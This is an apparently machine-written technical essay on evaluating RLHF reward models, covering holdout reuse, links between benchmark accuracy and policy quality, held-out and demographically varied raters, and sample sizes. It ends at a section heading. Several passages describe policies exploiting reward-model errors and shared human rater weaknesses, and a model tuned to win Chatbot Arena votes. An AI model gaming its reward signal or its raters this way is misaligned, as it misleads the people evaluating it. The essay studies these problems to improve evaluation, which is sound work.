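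The problem also arises when language models are the judges, including when a second judge checks a policy trained on rubric rewards. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that most of the judges it tested strongly favoured models trained on data that the judge itself had generated. Giving such a judge new prompts would not remove the bias.

### Predicted and actual crowdworker preferences

Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of their final policies from different points in training. They expressed the results as scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning 10 times out of 11. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so the reward model's scores can be converted into a predicted Elo score for each snapshot. These predictions were significantly higher than the Elo scores from the crowdworkers' choices.

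Appendix B of the paper traces much of the shortfall, which looks like over-optimisation, to a difference between the conversations used for the predictions and those in the crowdworker test. The predictions came from single responses to held-out prompts, in which other models had written the earlier turns of the conversation, whereas the competing snapshots wrote every assistant turn in the crowdworker test. When the researchers applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' actual conversations, its predictions moved much closer to the crowdworkers' Elo scores.

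Next they ignored the size of the scores and counted only which response in each pair the reward model scored higher. This made little difference, so the conversion from scores to win rates was not the main problem. The remaining shortfall came from the reward model and the crowdworkers ranking the same responses differently.

Bai and colleagues attribute "a significant proportion" of the shortfall to the change in conversations, but don't give a percentage. A developer who compares rewards on one set of prompts with human ratings on another could therefore mistake the effect of different prompts for over-optimisation. The developer can avoid this by having the reward model and the raters judge the same responses.

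### Refreshing the data

Held-out comparisons also go out of date because the policy soon writes better responses than the ones they contain. Bai and colleagues therefore deployed their latest policies to crowdworkers, collected new comparisons, and retrained the reward model and the policy on the old and new data. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they deployed several snapshots at once.

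They then measured the final reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from each stage. It was 74% on responses from the initial model, 70% on responses chosen by best-of-n sampling (usually the best of 16), and 67% on responses from the RLHF policies. Bai and colleagues concluded that better responses are harder to tell apart. The reward model had trained on all three kinds of data, so unfamiliarity is not the obvious explanation. Its advantage over guessing fell from 24 points to 17, and a developer who tested it only on comparisons from the initial model would have missed this.

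The new data also improved the policy. In a controlled comparison, one policy used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage, and the other used a reward model trained on the same number drawn equally from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

Meta's researchers also collected comparisons weekly for Llama 2, since a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade as the policy changes. They held out 1,000 examples from each batch, which gave them recent test data as well as recent training data. Scores on successive batches are hard to compare, though, because the task gets harder. Keeping an old test set alongside the new one helps distinguish a worse reward model from a harder test.

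### How a holdout wears out

Even a cleanly separated test set becomes less trustworthy each time a developer uses it to make a choice. Suppose a developer measures the win rates of 20 equally good checkpoints on 625 prompts each. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/625}$, or 2 points. Because the checkpoints are equally good, they differ in score only by luck. The expected maximum of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.87, so the highest-scoring checkpoint looks about $2 \times 1.87 \approx 3.7$ points better than it is. The overestimate would be 2.3 points with 5 checkpoints and 5.0 with 100.

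Checkpoints tested on the same prompts have correlated errors, which reduces the overestimate by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is now that correlation. At $\rho = 0.5$, the overestimate falls from 3.7 points to 2.6. Checkpoints also usually differ in quality. If their true win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors are independent, the best of 20 will look about 5.3 points better than the average, and half of that lead will be real. Choosing the top checkpoint is still sensible, but its score is too high to report.

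*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that two identical copies of a model submitted to Chatbot Arena scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference was within the margins of error of about 20 points, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. The paper also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in early 2025. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10, the highest score would be about 20 points too high.

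The remedy is to choose on one set and report on another. Let $q_i$ be the true win rate of checkpoint $i$, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be its errors on two separate sets of prompts, A and B. The developer picks the checkpoint $k$ with the highest $q_i + a_i$. This favours lucky errors, so $a_k$ is positive on average. The errors on B had no influence on the choice, so $b_k$ still averages zero and

$$\mathbb{E}[q_k + b_k] = \mathbb{E}[q_k].$$

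The score on B is therefore right on average, no matter how many checkpoints the developer compared on A. But splitting the 1,250 prompts in half makes the score less precise, raising its standard error from 1.4 points to 2.

The argument fails if A and B contain prompts from the same users or near-copies of each other's prompts, because the errors on the two sets are then related. It also fails if a team that dislikes its result on B trains another policy and tests it on B again, because the team is then selecting on B. After 20 such attempts, the best result is as inflated as before.

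Using two sets removes the effect of luck but not of bias. The developer can use the reward model to choose on set A, but the score on set B should come from people or from an evaluator that does not share the reward model's errors.

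## What accuracy on unseen comparisons says about the trained policy

The most common test of a reward model uses human comparisons that the developer set aside before training. The developer runs the reward model on both responses in each comparison and counts how often the labeller's choice gets the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. The test does not involve a policy, and it is popular because it takes little compute. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, whereas Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their largest policy. If accuracy predicted how good the trained policy would be, developers could compare reward models without training a policy against each one.

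### Why accuracy has a ceiling

No reward model can predict every human choice, because people disagree about which response is better. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models only on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, and the one with 1.3 billion did so 62.4% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The larger model therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have, on a kind of text it had never trained on.

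A reward model can, however, agree with labellers more often than they agree with each other. If a share $p$ of labellers prefer the more popular response in a pair, two labellers picked at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A reward model that always scores the more popular response higher agrees with a random labeller with probability $p$, which is at least as large. If every pair of news summaries divided the labellers in the same proportion, an agreement rate of 66.9% would imply that $p$ is about 79%, and a perfect reward model would be about 79% accurate. But if labellers were unanimous on a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree about 67% of the time, and no reward model could do better than that. The highest achievable accuracy lies between these two figures, and a developer can estimate it by having several people label each pair.

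The ceiling on accuracy also depends on the task and the people making the comparisons. On a sample of Reddit comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be excellent on one test set and mediocre on another.

Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses. When both summaries came from policies trained with human feedback, Stiennon and colleagues' reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time. ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on summaries from the trained policy.

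### How an accurate reward model can produce a bad policy

Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad, but the reward model scores it above all the others and ranks every other pair correctly. A random pair contains a bad response about 0.2% of the time, so the reward model's accuracy is about 99.8%. Best-of-1,000 returns a bad response whenever at least one of the 1,000 draws is bad, and the probability of that is

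$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

With best-of-16, the probability is only 1.6%. With best-of-10,000, it is almost 100%.

Real reward models make many other errors, which hide this one. An accuracy of 67% measured on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A loss of 0.2 points is too small for such a test to detect, even though the error behind it would ruin most of the answers that best-of-1,000 selects.

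Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a more general result. They measure a reward model's error on one prompt by $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over the starting policy's responses. They then compare whatever a developer can achieve with some better policy $\pi^*$, and call the shortfall in true reward the regret. For any method of choosing a response with the reward model's scores and samples from the starting policy, there are cases in which

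$$\text{regret} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

$C$ is large when the better policy relies on responses that the starting policy rarely writes. If $\pi^*$ always gives a response that the starting policy writes one time in 1,000, $C$ is 1,000. The regret can then be about 0.4, even with a typical error $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

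This is because rare responses have little effect on an average. An error of size $e$ on a response with probability $p$ adds only $pe^2$ to the average squared error. If the reward model is wrong by the full length of the scale about a one-in-1,000 response, that adds 0.001, well below the 0.0025 allowed by $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

This worst-case result shows that bad cases exist for every method, not that they are typical. It also concerns squared error on a single prompt, whereas accuracy counts correctly ranked pairs over many prompts and ignores the size of the errors. Huang and colleagues note that average squared error may not be the tightest measure, so their bounds may be too pessimistic. Still, they saw the problem in practice when they used an open reward model to choose among n answers to school mathematics problems. The share of correct answers rose with n and then fell.

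Reinforcement learning may be less vulnerable than best-of-n to reward model errors on rare responses. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient methods, which RLHF usually uses. In these methods, a response influences the update in proportion to its probability, so a response that the policy almost never writes has almost no effect. They proved that if two reward functions differ only on sufficiently rare responses, the policies trained on them stay close for a given length of training. The proof assumes a simple kind of policy, exact gradients and a single prompt. More importantly, the responses must be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so the guarantee is much weaker for long runs.

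### How well benchmarks predict the result

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to test how well RewardBench 2 scores predict performance in best-of-n sampling. They generated 16 responses per prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on demonstrations, for seven sets of tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. They scored each reward model by the quality of the responses it ranked highest. The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87.

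That is a strong result from a large sample, but the conditions were favourable. Choosing the best of 16 responses is light optimisation, which seldom exposes rare errors. The researchers also used a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger models got so many answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, all starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine evaluation tasks. They call a reward model on-policy if it was built from the same model family as the policy. Some of the others were built from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and some were trained on different prompts from the policy.

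| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after reinforcement learning | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family and prompts, decent score | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Same family and prompts, poor score | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Different starting model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

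The three reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, yet the policies trained against them barely improved. The one that scored 72.9 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 54.5, while a reward model from the policy's own family scored only 49.8 and produced a policy that scored 60.2. Among the 14 reward models that scored above 45, the correlation between benchmark score and policy quality, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.7, mainly because the mismatched reward models scored well. Among the nine well-matched reward models, the benchmark score made almost no difference to policy quality.

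A low score was still a useful warning, since all three poor reward models led to worse policies than the nine good matches. The evidence about mismatch is thinner because it rests on five reward models, three of which share a starting model. Malik and colleagues repeated those runs with a smaller KL penalty and found the same gap. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's family, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

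They also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any decline later in training. Their results therefore show how much a policy can gain from a reward model when someone with access to the evaluation tasks decides when to stop training. A developer without that access might do worse, and the benchmark might predict the results less well.

Other correlations between accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning are weaker. Shang and colleagues trained each of four small language models against 13 reward models and used another reward model to provide the gold score. The Spearman correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in gold score was below 0.4 for all four language models, and negative in some settings. This measure compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With 13 reward models, it has to reach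 about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Both responses in each pair are of good general quality, but only one meets the user's own criteria. The Spearman correlation between accuracy on the benchmark and later performance was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two older personalised test sets had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

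These correlations come from only six reward models. A random ordering of six models would give a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy are narrow, based on roughly 1,000 pairs per subject area, but they don't measure how well the correlation would hold for other reward models. The least accurate of the six did little better than guessing, yet it came second in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Two of the others produced policies that scored worse on average than the untrained policy, although both had been right on more than 60% of pairs in every subject area.

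### Why equal accuracy can lead to unequal policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied which features of a test set make accuracy more informative. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model in turn supplied the gold score while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the gain in gold score from optimising a policy against the proxy, as a share of the gain from optimising against the gold score directly.

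On the original RewardBench data, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The 90 combinations are far from independent because they come from only ten reward models. Those models differ only in random label noise, so the experiment leaves out the consistent biases in human preferences that a policy can exploit.

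Even so, reward models with similar accuracy often led to policies of quite different quality. Wen and colleagues compared this with the predictions of the noise model that Gao and colleagues had considered, in which accuracy determines how much of the apparent gain is real. Their equations simplify to

$$\text{real share of the gain} = \cos^2(\pi a),$$

where $a$ is the proxy's accuracy at predicting which response has the higher gold score. An accuracy of 75% means that half of the gain is real, and 90% means that about nine tenths is. Two reward models with equal accuracy should then be equally useful, and the gold score should never fall. In the experiment, some combinations fitted this pattern, but others with similar accuracy showed a clear fall in the gold score. Accuracy counts errors without recording where they are, and the damage depends on whether they favour responses that optimisation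 can reach.

Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy to partly account for this. Their version ignores a wrongly ranked pair if the worse response still scores below the policy's average reward, because training generally makes such responses less likely anyway. The adjusted measure usually predicted the policy's gain better than ordinary accuracy did, though its correlations also stayed below 0.4. A developer needs samples from the policy to compute it, since whether an error is harmful can depend on the policy.

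Some reward model errors even help the policy. In one of their simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. A policy that starts out much more likely to write the mediocre response gets stuck on it for a long time when it trains on the true rewards. If the reward model instead gives the mediocre response −1, which an accuracy test would count as an error, the policy moves straight to the best one.

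### What to put in the test set

Wen and colleagues found that the quality of the responses in a test pair mattered more than which model wrote them. Accuracy was most informative about best-of-n on pairs of a middling response and a poor one, and about reinforcement learning on pairs of a very good response and a middling one, presumably because reinforcement learning pushes the policy further towards high scores. Accuracy also became a worse predictor of the results of reinforcement learning as the researchers rewrote more of the test prompts.

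Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five also raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for reinforcement learning and from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n. When the total number of human comparisons was fixed, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n but gave no significant advantage for reinforcement learning.

Their results give less support to drawing the responses from the policy itself. For reinforcement learning, test sets made up entirely of the starting policy's responses had a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the original mixture, a difference within the margin of error. For best-of-n, the correlation was lower, at 0.64 compared with 0.75. But these responses were ordinary samples from a policy before training, which would rarely include the responses that training later favours.

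There is still a good reason to use the policy's own responses. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses is generally not the best fit for a later policy's responses, even with unlimited comparisons, unless it can represent human preferences exactly. They retrained the reward model partway through, weighting each old comparison by the current policy's probability of writing both responses divided by the starting policy's probability of doing so. This needed no new labels and led to better policies in summarisation and chat.

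A developer could weight an old test set in the same way to estimate accuracy on the current policy's responses, but only while the policy is close to its starting point. As the policy moves away, a few pairs soon account for most of the estimate, because a pair whose responses have both become 20 times as likely has a weight of 400. The developer then needs new responses and human judgements of them.

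The choice of responses matters most for rare errors. For the reward model that overrates one bad response in 1,000, suppose a developer can pay people to read four responses to each of 100 prompts. If the developer picks the 400 responses at random, the chance that at least one is bad is only one in three. If the developer instead draws 1,000 responses per prompt and shows people the highest-scoring one along with three random ones, about 63 of the 100 top responses will be bad. People read the same number of responses either way, and the second method only requires more computation.

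The test also needs the random responses, because high-scoring responses alone cannot reveal good responses that the reward model scores too low. When comparing several reward models, the developer should include the responses that each one scores highest. A test built from only one model's highest-scoring responses would contain more of that model's mistakes than of the others', which would make it look worse by comparison.

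## Ratings from people who did not label the training data

A policy can learn to please the people who labelled its reward model's training data without pleasing anyone else. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this in 2019 when they used human feedback to train summarisation models. Their labellers liked summaries that copied passages from the source, so the model learned to copy heavily. Stiennon and colleagues, who built on this work, recall that the labellers thought the summaries were good while the researchers thought they were fairly poor. More ratings from the same labellers would not have revealed the problem.

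Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers much more closely. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and kept checking whether the labellers agreed with them. This supervision helped the labellers agree with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%, ±4 points).

The researchers had defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", and the labellers learned to apply that standard. Other readers may want something else from a summary. Close supervision also makes labellers' judgments more alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how outsiders would judge. A developer needs raters from outside the project to find that out.

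### Held-out labellers for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found that held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labellers did.

The researchers also divided their labellers into five groups. They trained reward models on comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% (±0.4) of the choices made by labellers in their training groups and 69.6% (±0.9) of those made by the group left out. Their advantage over random guessing (50%) fell from 22.4 percentage points to 19.6, about seven eighths of its original size.

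These results are good evidence that InstructGPT had not just learned the quirks of individual labellers, but much weaker evidence about a different population. All five groups came from one team that had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions. The held-out labellers were not screened, but they came from the same vendors. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labellers, so they show no sign of being a more varied group.

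Using GPT-3 as the baseline also made the test easy to pass. Training labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, largely because GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all. People with quite different tastes could still agree on which output was better. Preferences between two policies that both follow instructions would depend more on taste and would be more likely to differ between groups.

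Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that InstructGPT was aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. They called for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree. They also pointed out that the labellers had not written the prompts. Both groups of labellers therefore had to guess what the customer wanted, and they could have made the same wrong guess.

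### Whose opinions reward models reflect

According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many preference judgements come from a very small pool of annotators, some of whom work for the organisation that trains the model.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured whose opinions seven open reward models reflected. It used multiple-choice questions that people had already answered. Each reward model scored every possible answer, and a softmax function turned the scores into percentages. Elle then compared these with the percentages of people in each demographic group who chose each answer, on a scale from 0 for a complete mismatch to 1 for a perfect match.

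The reward models' match with all respondents in PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in many countries, ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Part of this range may reflect the scale of the models' scores rather than differences in opinion. If a reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, the softmax converts the scores to 73% and 27%. Doubling both scores gives 88% and 12%, though the ranking of the answers stays the same.

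The ranking of groups by how closely a reward model matched them is more informative, and it was fairly consistent across models. On questions from American opinion surveys, the average Spearman correlation between two reward models' rankings of 60 demographic groups was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. Elle found no evidence that adding a description of the target group to the prompt corrected the bias.

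When a developer checks a policy with a second reward model, that model may therefore reflect much the same people's preferences as the first. The evidence is limited because the reward models date from 2023 and survey answers differ from a chatbot's responses. But it is a reason to recruit new people instead of relying on another model to represent them.

### Differences between countries and age groups

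Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to express different values. For example, a reply to someone grieving might draw on religious faith or avoid it. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts.

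People in every country varied widely in the values they preferred. The models' English answers almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of the participants' preference scores. The 41% is approximate because the answers were classified by a GPT-4o judge, which was 80–91% accurate on examples the researchers had labelled.

Any test with new raters can miss differences in what people want, because raters can only choose between the responses they see. In 60–80% of cases, four answers sampled from the same model included none that expressed traditional values or none that emphasised security. If both responses in a pair are secular, a religious rater and a secular rater may make the same choice, and the developer will wrongly conclude that they want the same thing. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four responses representing diverse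 values, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. A developer testing a policy on a new population should add some responses written this way to the policy's own.

Several projects now train models for particular countries and test them on new people in different ways. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models for seven countries, tested on the 15% of PRISM users held out in each country. This tests whether a reward model works for new people from a country it already covers. To learn whether it works in a new country, a developer would have to leave a whole country out of training.

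*PLURAL* (2026) presents about 500,000 synthetic comparisons for 20 countries, generated from a survey of values. Training on them reduced the average error in matching a country's values by up to 27.7% relative to strong baselines. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting responses more representative of their national values. This is useful confirmation from outside the synthetic data, although the test averaged fewer than 60 people per country. It also leaves open whether people would find the responses more helpful.

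Preferences also vary within countries. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in conversation. The authors work for Prolific, a company that supplies research participants. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

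Ranks can exaggerate such differences, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically and small changes in preference could move them several places. Still, a developer who recruited mostly young raters would have overrated the Mistral model.

### Llama 4 and the voters of Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena constantly gains new raters because anyone can vote, and it hides the models' names from them. In April 2025, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on the site for its open model Llama 4 Maverick, but the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the released model. LMArena, which runs the site, responded that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025).

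The experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena. The released model ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matchups, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The experimental version dropped from second to fifth after an adjustment for length and formatting.

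Meta said it had been testing a chat-optimised version and denied training on test sets. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Whether or not Meta acted fairly, it could use its private variants to study the voter population in advance, even though the voters themselves were new people in a blind test.

It is less clear how other people would have judged the experimental version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that Arena's users lean towards developers, but a fondness for long, cheerful answers may be common elsewhere too. The fall from second to 32nd compares two different models, and The Decoder cautions that the score gaps between neighbouring models are often tiny. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page placed the released model 15th of 101 at launch on an index of many benchmarks, which is respectable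 but well below what a customer would expect from second place on Arena.

### How to set up the comparison

The raters should come from the people who will use the system or whom it will affect, and these can be different people. If a letting agency uses a model to write to tenants, the staff can judge whether it saves them time, but the tenants are better judges of whether the letters are clear. If the available raters do not match the intended population, the developer can weight their answers to correct for the difference. Suppose young people prefer a new policy 60% of the time and older people 45% of the time. A sample that is 80% young gives a win rate of 57%. If 40% of users are young, the weighted win rate is 51%.

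Raters should not know which model wrote which response, and the order of the responses should be random. For conversations, Petrova and colleagues sent each message to both models at once, so participants compared the models on the same questions. Each conversation had to last at least three turns, which gives people more to judge than a single answer.

Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. If a developer changes both the raters and the instructions, it is hard to tell which caused a difference in the results. One solution is to give half of the new raters the original instructions and ask the other half which response they would rather receive. A difference between the halves then comes from the instructions.

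Length needs a separate analysis. Stiennon and colleagues' policies wrote longer summaries than people did, and adjusting for length lowered labellers' preference for the policies by about 5 points. After the adjustment, labellers still preferred the largest policy's summaries about 65% of the time. A longer summary may be better because it covers more of the post, so the adjusted figure is not necessarily the right one. Reporting both figures shows readers how much of the gain depends on length.

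The developer should choose the groups beforehand and report results for each one. Petrova and colleagues' study had 22 groups. Testing each of them at the usual 5% level would flag about one by chance, even if no group differed from the rest. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping each respondent's answers where privacy allows, so that researchers can check whether a good national result holds for groups within the country.

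Where correctness matters, some raters should be experts, since ordinary raters often miss factual errors. In a study by Petrova and colleagues, participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when they chose an overall winner, but in 65% when they judged trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, or a short chat may have given participants no way to tell. For a medical answer, a doctor can check the advice and patients can judge whether they understand it. The developer should record the two judgements separately.

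### How many comparisons to collect

Suppose a new policy truly wins 55% of comparisons against the old one. To distinguish this from 50%, a developer needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

independent comparisons, where $\delta$ is the distance from 50%, here 0.05. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the policies are evenly matched. The result is about 780 comparisons. With that many, the standard error is 1.8 points, so an observed win rate above 53.5% counts as significant, and a policy with a true win rate of 55% will exceed that four times out of five.

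The number of comparisons needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks, from about 200 to detect a 60% win rate to about 4,900 to detect 52%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends a 90% chance of detection, which raises the requirement for 55% to about 1,050. By the same standard, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether medical language models favour their own answers, needed about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate.

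Lee emphasises that an inconclusive result often means there were too few judgements, and does not show that the models are equal. Lee suggests planning the study with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. But a pilot of 50 has a standard error of about 7 points, so a result of 56% could easily come from a true win rate of 50% or 62%. It is safer to decide on the smallest improvement worth having and calculate the sample size from that.

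Ties increase the number of pairs needed. If raters call 10% of pairs a tie and the developer discards these, getting 780 usable votes would take about 870 pairs. At the 65% tie rate for trust, ethics and safety, it would take about 2,200.

To detect a difference of 5 points between two groups' win rates, the developer needs about 1,570 comparisons from each group. That is four times as many in total as it needs to detect a single win rate of 55%. A small study that reports "similar" agreement for new raters and training labellers may therefore have missed a difference large enough to matter.

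The formula also assumes that every comparison is independent, which fails when a few people supply most of them. Suppose raters' personal win rates for the new policy have a standard deviation of 10 points around an average near 50%. With $R$ raters who each judge $k$ pairs, the variance of the overall win rate is

$$\frac{0.01}{R} + \frac{0.24}{Rk}.$$

The standard error is 1.8 points if 800 people judge one pair each, 2.1 if 80 people judge ten each, and 3.9 if eight people judge 100 each. Even unlimited comparisons from those eight people would only lower it to 3.5. With only eight people, a true lead of 5 points would usually go undetected.

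*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for training reward models. With a fixed number of raters, collecting more comparisons from each one eventually stops lowering the paper's bound on the error. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a rater newly drawn from the population. Recruiting and instructing people costs money, so a developer will usually choose a number of raters in between, such as the 80 people in the example.

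### Telling differences in taste from mistakes

A drop in preference among new raters does not by itself show over-optimisation, because the new raters may want different things from the training labellers. A policy that writes formal answers for lawyers has not failed if teenagers find them stiff. But some of the disagreement may instead come from carelessness, or from one group being wrong.

Repeat ratings can measure the carelessness. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. This is what would happen if each person had a settled view of every item but recorded the opposite 15% of the time. Two people with the same view would then agree with each other about 75% of the time, and two people with opposite views about 25% of the time. If $d$ is the share of pairs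 on which two people really differ, they agree at a rate of

$$0.75(1-d) + 0.25d.$$

If the raters agreed on 65% of pairs, they would have given different answers on 35% but really differed on about 20%. If InstructGPT's training labellers were this inconsistent, carelessness alone would explain nearly all their disagreement.

The developer should spread repeat ratings of the same pair over several days. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between annotators from variation that arises during labelling. If a tired rater judges a pair twice in one sitting, the tiredness affects both answers, and the two answers may look like a settled preference.

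It also helps to have several people judge each pair. In PRISM, only one person rated the responses to each prompt, which makes it hard to separate differences between people from differences between prompts. Zhang and colleagues later collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people for their Community Alignment dataset. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the responses.

Repeat ratings cannot show whether a consistent rater is right. Someone who always prefers the answer with more citations, and never checks them, will be perfectly consistent. Written reasons can help, and annotators gave them for 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. One annotator preferred a response for its "measured advice" on child development, which is mostly a matter of taste. If the annotator had said that the response gave the correct dose of a medicine, someone could have checked it. Reasons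 are incomplete evidence, since people often cannot say exactly why they prefer something. Written reasons can also expose private information. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which models how individual annotators explain their labels, warns that repeated patterns may reflect a person's background or beliefs, and calls for consent and anonymity.

The most direct way to tell labelling mistakes from differences in taste is to include some pairs in which one response contains an error the developer has verified, such as a wrong dose. If the training labellers reject that response 60% of the time and the new raters reject it 90% of the time, the training labellers are making more mistakes, and the developer should correct their labels. If both groups reject it 90% of the time but disagree about how blunt the answer should be, the disagreement about bluntness is probably a matter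 of taste. These pairs should look like the others, or raters will take more care over them than usual.

Group averages can also hide differences within a group. *Beyond Consensus* cautions that demographic identity explains disagreement on only some tasks and does not reliably predict an individual's choices. If older raters prefer a policy 45% of the time, many of them still prefer it, and a separate version for older users would suit some of them worse.

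Real differences in taste remain a problem for a developer who uses a single reward model. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A policy that always gives the more popular answer disappoints nearly half its users. The researchers propose a reward model that learns a shared set of features, such as length or tone, and a separate set of weights for each person. After 30 comparisons from a new person, it predicted that person's other choices well. But the people were simulated, each defined by liking or disliking 13 properties of a text, and a further test used other reward models in place of users. Real people are less consistent and may need to provide many more comparisons.

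## When human raters make the same mistakes as the reward model

New raters can reveal that a policy has learned one group's tastes, but not that it has learned to exploit a weakness most people share. Collecting more votes on each pair of answers can make such a shared error worse. Suppose each rater independently has a 30% chance of preferring the wrong answer in a pair. A majority vote among five raters then picks the wrong answer 16% of the time. But if the wrong answer is persuasive enough that each rater has a 60% chance of preferring it, the majority picks it 68% of the time.

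### A preference for agreement

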